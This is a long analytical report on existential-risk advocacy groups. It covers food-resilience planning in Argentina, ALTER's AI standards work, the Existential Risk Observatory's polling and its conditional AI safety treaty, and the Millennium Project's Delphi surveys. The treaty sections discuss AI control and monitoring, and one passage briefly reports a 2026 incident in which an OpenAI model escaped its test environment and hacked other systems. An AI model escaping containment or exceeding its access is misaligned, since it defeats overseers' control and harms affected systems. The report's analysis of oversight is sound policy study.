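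The claim about Australia shows how descriptions can become inflated. In a fundraising appeal, *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience*, JuanGarcia (2025) wrote of "federal collaborations in Australia". Nine days later, JuanGarcia and colleagues described a round table at the Australian National University with officials from the emergency management agency, two departments and the prime minister's department. There may have been other contacts, but the main work in Australia was still to come, as it was in Southeast Asia. The appeal lists an Australian food resilience strategy, at $90,000 to $130,000, among the projects that still needed money. A similar project for Southeast Asia would cost $90,000 to $140,000.

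### What local groups add

In Argentina, ORCG mostly provided access to the government. ALLFED had the food models, but the plan needed people who could interview officials in Spanish and find their way through the 110 offices. ORCG also surveyed specialists in nine Latin American countries about laboratory safety and public health, which an English-speaking institute would have found difficult. The specialists most wanted training and stronger regulation. ORCG's report on Latin America and global catastrophic risks has a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, which according to ORCG attracted considerable media attention.

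The group's priorities also differed between its two regions. Spain belongs to the European Union, which had a new AI law to implement, and ORCG (2024) took part in drafting the law's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Argentina has a large farm surplus and a disaster plan that was due for renewal, so ORCG's main project there was about food.

A method that relies on local partners is vulnerable when a partner withdraws, because the trust that officials have in a particular person is hard to transfer. ORCG had money for its AI work through 2025 but lacked funds in other areas. By November 2025 ALLFED was taking over the Latin American contacts of what it called the ORCG "project" and planned to use them for policy work across the region, but it had just halved its own budget.

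The Israeli group ALTER (the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience) says it works mainly on AI policy, especially technical standards. In April 2026 its leader, David Manheim, attended an international standards meeting in Singapore, where he worked on a nearly final standard for human oversight of AI systems. ALTER wants that standard to make clear that a company can't meet the requirement just by naming a person who is nominally in charge. It has also pressed for another standard, on the risks of generative AI, to mention bioterrorism and loss of control explicitly. These standards aren't binding, but courts and regulators may later use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

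ALTER's work on biological risk depends on being in Israel, unlike the work above, which could take place almost anywhere. At the annual seminar of the health ministry council that regulates research on disease agents, Manheim spoke about when to worry about people misusing AI. Conversations about updating Israel's biosafety laws followed, but much of this is now on hold because of the war, and ALTER doesn't know when it will resume. The group has also published a proposal for an Israeli early-warning system for new diseases, modeled on an American idea called ThreatNet. ALTER argues that a small country with advanced hospitals and expertise in genetics would be a good place for a pilot.

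A national group knows the right officials in its own government, but it can't turn to another government when those officials are busy with an emergency. During Israel's war, ALTER's work on standards continued because an international committee does not stop when one member country is at war.

In New Zealand, the researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied which islands could serve as refuges, where an organized society would continue if much of the world collapsed. Their 2022 study identified New Zealand and Australia as promising. ALLFED and ORCG saw Argentina as a source of food for others, but Boyd and Wilson's work was still an essential basis for the Argentine plan, according to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Growing enough food would not alone make New Zealand safe. In his interview for the plan, Boyd said that logistics matter as much as the science, because a country that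 produces plenty of food may still depend on others for fertilizer, pesticides and fuel.

The southern hemisphere matters because most targets in a nuclear war, and the worst of the cooling, would be in the north. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand also export a lot of food, so their decisions in the first months would affect many other countries. A plan in Buenos Aires or Canberra is therefore more valuable to the rest of the world than a similar plan in a country of the same size that imports its food. Outside donors have a reason to pay for such plans because national governments would undervalue benefits that go largely to people who don't vote there.

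### Looking for a law, a plan or a budget line

The most concrete result of this work so far is the Argentine chapter of a manual. JuanGarcia and colleagues' review of 2025 lists meetings, studies and a grant, but no law or budget that a government adopted because of ALLFED.

Because the subject is obscure, the influence of these groups is easier to check. Mariana Antonietta, an Argentine crop scientist who works with ALLFED, told the team that no scientific or public body in Argentina had considered a loss of sunlight, and La Ruffa confirms in the foreword that the national plan didn't cover it. If a later plan includes the subject, ORCG and ALLFED are by far the most likely reason. ORCG's part in the EU's AI Act is much harder to trace.

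Words in a plan would still be weak evidence of preparation. A named office responsible for the problem, or a budget for it, would be stronger evidence. So would practical work, such as the agricultural research institute testing cold-tolerant crops or the security ministry rehearsing a year without a normal harvest. For the American project, the evidence would be a clause that suspends the biofuel rules in a food emergency. An outsider can check these things without relying on the group that proposed them.

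Some evidence of influence is much weaker. ALTER reports that language models gave a 40% probability that its 2025 paper on audit standards for AI had informed a recent proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A language model has no information about what Hassabis or his staff read, so the figure is little more than a guess based on similar wording. A citation in the proposal or a statement from someone who helped write it would be much stronger evidence.

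JuanGarcia cites an estimate by CEARCH, a research group that compares charitable causes, that policy advocacy on nuclear and volcanic winter is about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell. An estimate like that depends on the chance that a government adopts a plan and carries it out. If a national plan costs $100,000, roughly what ALLFED wants for Australia, and one attempt in ten leads to real preparation, each success costs $1 million. That would be cheap for a measure that could feed millions of people. At one success in a thousand attempts, it would cost $100 million, and the case for funding it would depend much more on how likely a nuclear winter is.

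These changes can take a long time, which is another reason for caution. ALTER has also campaigned for iodized salt in Israel, an ordinary public health measure that many countries adopted long ago. It calls the campaign a nominal success, but in mid-2026 the regulations were still under review and had not yet reached public comment.

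## The Existential Risk Observatory's media campaign and treaty proposal

ORCG and ALTER take their proposals directly to officials, whereas the Existential Risk Observatory tries to influence governments through newspapers and voters. Otto Barten, who founded it in 2021, had previously worked on climate change. He helped build wind turbines, protested with Extinction Rebellion, and ran a start-up that charged electric cars when solar and wind power were plentiful. In a podcast interview, Metacast's *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), he traced his change of direction to a lecture by Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2020 he expected the start-up to need about ten years to scale up, and he thought AGI might arrive first and make the effort pointless.

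Barten now hopes that wider awareness will lead above all to regulation. Politicians tell him they would like to regulate AI because of the extinction risk but can't win their voters' support for it. He reasons that these politicians can act if the press informs the public and voters start to care. The Observatory also found in 2022 that people mostly learn about the subject in personal conversations, so it tries to inform columnists, academics and other opinion leaders, who then inform others.

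Recent legislation fits this theory only partly. Barten has blamed low awareness for the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models. But the legislature passed the bill despite public indifference, and the governor then vetoed it. The European Union also adopted its AI Act when few people connected AI with extinction, which Barten himself counts as a reason for hope. Higher awareness might still have made the governor's veto politically harder.

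### From all extinction risks to AI

The Observatory's stated remit covers every extinction risk. Its mission statement, as copied on a membership site, cites an estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction in the next hundred years. Speakers at its first conference included a nuclear weapons activist and the head of a climate group, and its early social media campaigns tried messages about climate and pandemics as well as AI.

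Its output since then has been almost entirely about AI, and by November 2024 Barten described its purpose as reducing AI existential risk. More recently, he announced TakeOverBench, a website that tracks how far AI is from being able to take over. The Observatory built it with PauseAI, a group campaigning for a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful systems. The Observatory is also working with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute to look for agreement among researchers on how AI could threaten humanity's existence.

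Barten justifies the narrower focus with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. If the total is one in six, AI accounts for 60% of it. These are one researcher's judgments, and even if they are right, the other 40% of the risk gets very little of the Observatory's attention.

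### Articles, debates and summit talks

The Existential Risk Observatory counted seven articles on existential risk and AI that Dutch national newspapers printed in 2021 without its help. It added two opinion pieces, one in *De Telegraaf*, the country's largest newspaper, and one in *Het Parool*, an Amsterdam daily. It reported this as a 29% increase, which met its 25% target. Because the starting number was so small, meeting the target took only two articles.

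To get the articles published, the Observatory found academic co-authors, hired a freelance publicist with journalism experience, and wrote to journalists who had shown interest in the subject. Many people in effective altruism avoid the press for fear of being misquoted, but an opinion piece lets the author control the text. The Observatory placed two more Dutch pieces in 2022, one with a co-author from the Future of Life Institute, and used them to ask the government for easy first steps such as more research on AI safety. A leading columnist then wrote about the risk, and another journalist proposed a public debate, which the Observatory took as a sign that opinion pieces can lead to wider coverage.

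The Observatory chose the United States as its second country after comparing six on how much they needed more awareness and how well it could work there. It rated the need as high in both the United States and China, but its own capacity in China as low. Otto Barten's TIME author page lists four articles. The first, in February 2023, argued that uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever. Two more, in July 2023 and May 2024, argued for a pause, and the fourth, on 15 November 2024, proposed a treaty. By May 2025 the Observatory had published about 40 media items.

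It also holds public events alongside the governments' AI summits. It organized the first event, in London in 2023, with the AI company Conjecture. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, the second took place next to Bletchley Park on the eve of the first summit, with Russell, a leading AI researcher, Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy, and the physicist Max Tegmark. In May 2024, an online event with Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, accompanied the Seoul summit. According to the Observatory's *AI Safety Summit Talks with Yoshua Bengio (remote)*, the official meetings happen behind closed doors, so citizens can't check what governments are doing about the risk.

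Members of parliament and journalists from TIME and *The Economist* have joined these debates. Barten wrote in 2024 that one event costs about $20,000 and that the events had helped to shape the summits' narratives toward concern for existential risk. He named no resulting bill, motion or summit text. The official series also moved away from that concern, from a "Safety" summit at Bletchley to an "Action" summit in Paris and an "Impact" summit in New Delhi.

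### How the treaty would work

In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory called for an immediate pause. Its *AI Policy Proposals* asked governments to cap the computing used to train a model at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the level of GPT-4. It argued that no known method could rule out extinction while a company trained a more capable model. A year later, Barten wrote in TIME that all current AI was far below the level at which humans could lose control of it. He said on the podcast that even if he were king, he would find it hard to order a pause, since AI was probably not yet dangerous enough and the economic reasons to continue were strong.

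Barten's answer to this difficulty is a conditional AI safety treaty, in which countries would agree now to stop dangerous training later if AI reaches a set danger point. He combined the older idea of a treaty against dangerous AI with AI companies' "responsible scaling policies", in which they promise extra precautions once their tests reveal certain capabilities. He doesn't trust companies to decide when the danger point has been reached, because their engineers own shares and focus almost entirely on making models more capable. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would decide instead.

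*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) turned the idea into a list of provisions. The table shows how the proposal changed.

| | Policy proposals, 2023 | TIME article, 2024 | Treaty paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | United States and United Kingdom first, then all countries | At least the United States and China | The United States and China must be among the members |
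| What triggers a halt | Any training run above the size limit | AI gets too close to loss of control | Institutes find an unacceptable risk, including from misuse |
| Who judges | Governments apply a fixed limit | AI safety institutes | AI safety institutes with access to the model's inner workings |
| What must stop | Larger training runs and research that makes AI more capable | Potentially unsafe training in all member countries | Development of the model concerned |
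| How others check | Governments track the hardware | Members verify each other | Trade and financial data, remote monitoring, inspections |

Under the 2025 version, an American company training a very large model would first cross a computing threshold. Its cloud provider would report the company's computing use. The American institute would then test the model at intervals during training, and accredited private auditors would check the company's security and risk management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the US government would have to make the company pause. Other members could check for hidden projects by tracking chip shipments, looking for large data centers from a distance, and demanding inspections.

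Scholefield and colleagues leave the size of the threshold to the institutes. The treaty proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, so the strictest would cover models 10,000 times smaller than the most lenient would. They describe the threshold as only a first filter and suggest the institutes could add other measures. The TIME version would exempt narrow systems, such as those for climate modeling or drug discovery.

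### When two institutes disagree

Suppose the American institute examines a half-trained model from the inside and judges the risk acceptable. The company has already released an early version to customers. Researchers at a Chinese institute test that version as ordinary users, with different prompts, and conclude that the finished model could escape human control.

Such a split could easily happen in good faith. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts in a test can greatly change the results, and that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. They therefore expect the institutes to recognize each other's findings, but that doesn't help when the findings conflict.

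The treaty proposal's wording supports two opposite outcomes if the Chinese institute isn't convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk. The proposal says the institutes should be convinced of this, so the company should pause. But it also says states should ensure a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. The institutes would not have reached that conclusion together, so training could continue.

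If only the home country's institute can stop a model, China will suspect it of protecting an American company and may stop restraining its own developers. If any institute can stop a model, each country gains a way to hold back its rival. The TIME version of the treaty would halt unsafe training in both countries, while the 2025 paper's version would stop only the American model, which could let a Chinese competitor catch up.

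One solution would be a short automatic pause, during which both institutes run agreed tests on the full model. The American company would have to show its most valuable secrets to foreign testers, which Washington would probably resist. Barten told the podcast that the choice between a network of institutes and a central agency was one of the "relative details", but in this case it would decide whether the treaty works.

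### Objections and replies

The podcast's hosts doubted that countries could detect cheating on an AI treaty when nuclear weapons have spread despite treaties. Barten replied that no nuclear war has happened since 1945, which he credits partly to treaties, though one host attributed it to luck. His better answer was that the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few specialized firms, including a single German company that makes the large mirrors the industry needs. A government can watch those firms much more easily than individual programmers.

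The treaty proposal would be weaker if dangerous models came to need fewer chips. In 2023 the Observatory wanted to ban research that makes AI more capable, because a breakthrough could cut the computing needed by several orders of magnitude. The proposed treaty contains no such ban, though Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to revise the threshold. They acknowledge that checking compliance may get harder as access to computing spreads. Of the four kinds of verification they compare, they consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible and devices built into chips the least feasible.

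A government may also refuse to stop because it expects its rival to continue. Barten replies that a treaty is meant to solve this problem, since each side stops only if the other does. According to the South China Morning Post's *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* (2025), a deal would also let joint controls on computing replace the restrictions that the United States imposes on China alone. That would give Beijing an incentive to agree, but Washington would give up an advantage.

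Barten also argues that skeptics have no rational reason to refuse to sign, because they would lose nothing by signing if the danger never arrived. This is true only of the pause, since the audits, reporting duties and inspections in the 2025 paper would apply from the start. Skeptics would also have to accept the risk that a foreign institute raises a false alarm.

Countries outside the treaty could still build dangerous systems. Barten expects the strongest members to prevent this out of self-interest, and Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share in AI's benefits are the most promising ways to attract more members. China's place in the treaty is a more immediate problem. Barten wrote in TIME that China had already set up a safety institute, but Scholefield and colleagues report that it has no official national one, only five institutions that together perform similar functions.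 The theory behind the campaign is also weaker in China, because its leaders don't depend on voters as American politicians do.

The hardest objection is that the suggested trigger is far too lenient for a risk of extinction. In TIME, Barten suggested allowing more general models whose risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, the level he said we accept for nuclear reactors. But a reactor accident damages only one region. If ten models stayed exactly at that limit for a century, and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 2%, a fifth of Ord's estimate for AI.

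Nobody can yet measure such a small risk either. The treaty would require something close to certifying that a system is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying its tests can't do that. They reply that institutes could combine tests with audits and safety cases, in which a developer sets out the evidence that the risk is below a set level. Barten accepts that deciding how close is too close will remain difficult, but argues that someone has to do it and that the institutes are in the best position. That is a good reason to give them the job, but it doesn't make their decisions reliable.

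### Reactions and rival proposals in 2026

Asked on the podcast in May 2025 how people had reacted, Barten said there was strong support among those who work on existential risk, although PauseAI and similar groups did not share his view on conditions. He named no government that supported the treaty. The Observatory has since become more hopeful about regulation. In a 2026 post, it reported that 34% of its American respondents named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction, up from 7% in 2022.

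Other campaigners have mostly asked for more than a conditional pause. Barten had listed Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, among those thinking in similar directions. Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) now calls for an outright ban on AI that far exceeds human abilities. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, by the British politician Lord Hunt, urged the UK to lead a pause on the most advanced models as governments met for the New Delhi summit. Hunt supported a 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that they can build it safely. Disagreement among experts would keep that ban in place, but might let training continue under the Observatory's treaty.

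Critics of pauses point to June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and that rival systems could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability. The article concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development. But the order applied to one company and left its rivals free to continue, a gap that a treaty between countries would address.

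Some foreign policy specialists have moved closer to Barten's position. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that a new dialogue could succeed where earlier ones had failed. In August, Thomas Greminger, head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, called for minimum safeguards in the South China Morning Post article *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. Barten's newspaper article urging Trump and Xi to negotiate appeared a year before Singer's, but the idea of talks between Washington and Beijing is too common to trace to him.

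## Whether awareness campaigns change public opinion

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the same open question since December 2022 to find out whether awareness of the danger from AI is growing, as its theory requires. Respondents list three events that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. The Observatory counts anyone who names AI as aware of the risk and everyone else as unaware. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

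The Observatory recruits adults in the United States who speak fluent English through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. It reports a sample size of 300. The table shows 95% ranges, calculated as if each survey were a random sample of that size.

| Survey | Named AI | Change since the previous survey | Range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 0 to 10 |
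| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | 3 to 15 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 points | 3 to 17 |

For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 34% and 300 people, this is 2.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 5 points either way. A comparison of two surveys includes the sampling error of both, so the margin for the latest rise is about 7 points.

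The rise since 2022 is much too large to be chance. The latest increase also looks real, but it amounts to about 30 people, from roughly 72 respondents who named AI in December 2025 to 102 in the summer. The change between 2023 and 2024 could easily be chance.

The Observatory also suspects that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after the launch of ChatGPT, though it calls this speculative. The data can't yet confirm an acceleration. The measured share rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.3 points a month after that. But if the true share in December 2025 was 27%, which is well within the margin of error, the two rates were about 0.6 and 0.9.

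### Who answers, and what counts as aware

The margins of error account only for chance in sampling, not for the fact that Prolific's users are volunteers. A reader commented on the Observatory's early results that these users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The reader advised reweighting the answers to match the population. The Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change, which is true but doesn't address whether the panel represents the public.

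This bias may distort the trend, because it may not affect every survey equally. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now. In a group with three liberals for every conservative, concern would have risen 14 points, against 9 in an evenly divided group. This calculation is crude, since it leaves out moderates and YouGov asks a different question, but it suggests that a left-leaning panel exaggerates how much public opinion has changed.

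The word "aware" is also misleading. Someone who has read all the arguments about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are more likely to end humanity counts as unaware. Readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* raised this objection. Barten agreed in principle but doubted it made much difference, because he thought very few people had three other serious extinction worries.

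British evidence contradicts him. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, put nearly the same question to 1,452 adults for the research group Rethink Priorities. Most people filled in all three lines. Climate change appeared on 58% of the lists, nuclear and similar weapons on 42%, pandemics on 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids on 25%. AI has to displace one of these to appear on a full list, so its share can grow because people worry less about something else. Fading worry about COVID-19 could have raised AI's share in a series that began in December 2022, when the pandemic was still recent.

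The Observatory also acknowledges that some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, so it considers neither the 24% nor the 34% very meaningful by itself. The title of the December post is less careful. When the Observatory asked people for the probability of extinction, many gave a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any danger in AI at all, although the trends were usually similar.

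### Campaigns or events

The Observatory tentatively attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI, what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, and the media attention that followed. In the best-known incident, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Observatory doesn't list its own articles and debates among the causes. It also linked the rise in early 2023 to news coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of that survey's participants had heard of.

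This modesty is appropriate, because a single national data series can't separate the campaign's effect from that of the news. The whole country was exposed to the same events that summer, and there is no comparison group that followed the incidents but could not have seen the Observatory's work. The campaign also reacts to events, since editors are more willing to print an article on uncontrollable AI when AI is already in the headlines. Published articles and public concern would therefore rise together even if the articles persuaded nobody.

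Comparing the Netherlands with the United States offers only weak evidence that campaigns work. The Observatory had been placing articles in the Netherlands for more than a year before its first survey, in which about 11% of Dutch respondents and 7% of Americans named AI, according to Rethink Priorities. An effective campaign could produce this difference, but the samples are too small to rule out chance, and the two countries differ in many ways besides the Observatory's presence.

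### Tests of articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory has more direct evidence about the effect of individual media items. In its first test, ten groups of 50 people from the United States and the Netherlands answered questions about extinction before and after reading or watching one item about AI. The Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports that an average of 40% of participants became more aware, meaning that they added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or moved it up. This share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles.

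In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. The table gives the results from its *AI X-risk in the News*.

| Item | More aware | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern (scale of 0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
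| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | – | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade better. But each item had 50 respondents, so the gap between *The Economist* and CNN amounts to two people. Fox's low scores may also reflect who was on the panel, because most Biden voters are unlikely to trust Fox. The scores are weak evidence of how Fox's own audience would respond to the same video.

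The participants also became more favorable to a pause. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium and Government Intervention* measured support for a halt of at least six months on training systems more advanced than GPT-4. Support rose from 24% to 39% for a pause by the companies, and from 22% to 35% for a government-imposed one. The Observatory reports majority support only by counting people who answered "maybe".

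Neither test had a control group that read about something else. People who answer a question, read an alarming article and immediately get the same question again can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. The "more aware" measure also counts a move down the list as no effect. If a fifth of participants moved AI up at random and another fifth moved it down, the measure would show a 20% success rate for an article that did nothing. The average estimates are better evidence because random rises and falls cancel out.

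The Observatory didn't contact participants again in either test. It cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, which would leave a lasting rise of around 3 points in the first test.

Even on generous assumptions, a few articles would barely affect the national figure. Suppose a million Americans read one, 40% become more aware, and half of those remain so. That is 200,000 people, or less than 0.1% of American adults. The tests don't measure the larger effect that the Observatory hopes to have through columnists and other opinion leaders.

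### What other surveys find

The share of people who seem worried depends heavily on how the pollster asks. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI unprompted, a few months after the Observatory's American figure of 15%. Both surveys recruited through Prolific, but Elsey and Moss weighted the answers by age, education, region, vote and other traits. When YouGov gave British respondents a list of threats in 2023, 17% picked AI or robots. Rethink Priorities suggests that fewer people may name AI unprompted because they don't think of it until someone mentions it, or because they think of it but worry that it sounds silly.

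Direct questions produce much higher figures. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll in which 27% of American voters called extinction from AI likely. In a September 2026 Politico poll, summarized in Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. The International Business Times headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) gives an even higher share.

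| Poll | Respondents | Task | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Name any three causes of extinction | 9% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, summer 2026 | 300 American adults | Name any three causes of extinction | 34% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 American registered voters | Say whether extinction from AI is likely | 27% |
| Blaze Media on Politico's poll, September 2026 | 2,064 American adults | Rate the risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% "almost certainly", 63% at least moderate |

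The open question is the strictest test of whether the idea comes to mind, while the direct questions partly measure how readily people agree with a frightening suggestion. A campaign could therefore greatly increase the share of people who mention the idea in answer to the open question without changing the results of the direct ones.

A worse problem for the Observatory's theory is that only 6% of voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. In the same poll, 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. Fewer than one in ten of those who think AI will probably end humanity ranked it that high. A politician would see little reward in these results for acting. Politico's poll is more encouraging, with 48% in favor of pausing AI development and 31% in favor of continuing, but it didn't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

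The most striking shift in opinion was in the least representative group, the audience of a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

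All of the roughly 180 attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a talk with that title. Their median estimate was already around 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed. The speaker also co-wrote the study, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

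Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the Observatory's view that newcomers are persuadable, but the groups are tiny, and newcomers who attend such a lecture are already curious.

### Whether talk of extinction puts people off

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. It gives three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and keep their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. And they engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, such as losing a job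 or a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in a test of 18 messages on six themes. They saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups.

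This is good evidence about which theme to lead with, but weaker evidence that extinction messages put people off. When people rank messages, one theme has to come last, even if every message makes them more likely to act. Participants were also predicting their own behavior, not actually signing anything. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the fear of death works this way for AI. Their focus groups also complicate the case for leading with jobs, because people cared about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics.

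They also wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk. That was reasonable in November 2025, but the Observatory's next two surveys and YouGov's figures for liberals contradict it.

Other experiments suggest that frightening messages can persuade. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, reports a study of 1,200 Americans in which fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for raising people's sense of risk. Conveying that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning support for it. In the Observatory's second test, Yudkowsky's demand to shut AI down, the bluntest of the seven items, raised estimates of extinction risk the most. The theory of defensive dismissal doesn't predict this, although people might dismiss a message only after a few days.

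Some critics worry instead that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as concerned about present harms.

Much of the dispute goes away once persuasion and mobilization are treated as separate questions. The Observatory's tests measure what people believe, while Trippenbach and colleagues measure what people say would move them to act. Jain's poll suggests that campaigns can persuade people without mobilizing them, but the Observatory's theory depends on both.

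A campaign may be able to combine several themes. The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI as they heard them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) identifies a sequence that worked with men and women of both political leanings. The sequence starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face incident, and then turns to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show whether it would work more widely, but a larger trial could test this.

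### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could randomly assign people to read an article about extinction, an article about jobs and children, one that follows the Engagious sequence, or one unrelated to AI. The participants should come from a randomly recruited panel, like the one used for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They would answer the baseline questions several weeks before reading, so that researchers don't compare answers given ten minutes apart, and answer again the day after reading and three months later.

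The outcomes should include the Observatory's open question, the rank of AI among political issues, and an action that takes some effort, such as sending a letter to a member of Congress. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, the extinction group would send no more letters than the group that read about something else. Detecting a 5-point difference in awareness would take about 1,300 people per group at the end, or more than 5,000 in total, and perhaps twice as many at the start, because people drop out. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were about that size. Fewer people send letters than hold opinions, so detecting a difference in letters could take even more people.

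Measuring how a message affects individual readers would not show whether a campaign changes national opinion. To test that, the Observatory could pick 40 regions, place opinion pieces in the local newspapers of a random half, and survey all 40 before and after. A national scandal would affect both halves equally, so any difference in how opinion changed would come from the campaign. Some readers would share the articles with people in other regions, which would make the measured effect somewhat smaller than the real one.

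## The Millennium Project: from expert surveys to a UN campaign on AGI

The Millennium Project also runs surveys, but it polls experts instead of the public and takes the results to the United Nations. Its ties to the UN date from its founding. Jerome Glenn, the American futurist who co-founded and still leads it, ran the American Council for the United Nations University from 1988 to 2007. According to The Millennium Project, two UN bodies and the US Environmental Protection Agency paid for the feasibility study that preceded its founding, and more than 200 futurists and scholars took part.

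The 72 nodes do much of the practical work, finding experts in their regions, translating questionnaires and running workshops. This lets a small office in Washington hear from people who might never answer a survey in English. For a study of work and technology up to 2050, The Millennium Project combined nine expert surveys with 30 national workshops. The project also tracks 15 "global challenges", including clean water, energy, organized crime and the status of women. It publishes its findings in the *State of the Future* report series, which has reached edition 20.0.

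### How a Delphi survey works

The project's main tool is the Delphi survey, which polls experts in repeated rounds. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organizers then send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague, and invite them to revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much, then report the median, the spread and the main arguments.

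The Millennium Project uses the Real-Time Delphi, a faster version of the Delphi method that has no rounds. The questionnaire stays online for weeks, and participants can return as often as they like to read new comments and change their answers.

Suppose five experts estimate how many countries will require a license for advanced AI in 2030. Expert A says 4 because legislatures take years to pass such laws. The others give higher numbers. The table shows two ways they might revise their answers.

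| Expert | First answer | Revised, if A's reasons persuade the others | Revised, if A gives way to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 15 | 8 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 30 | 15 | 23 |
| E | 45 | 20 | 27 |
| Median | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 41 | 16 | 11 |

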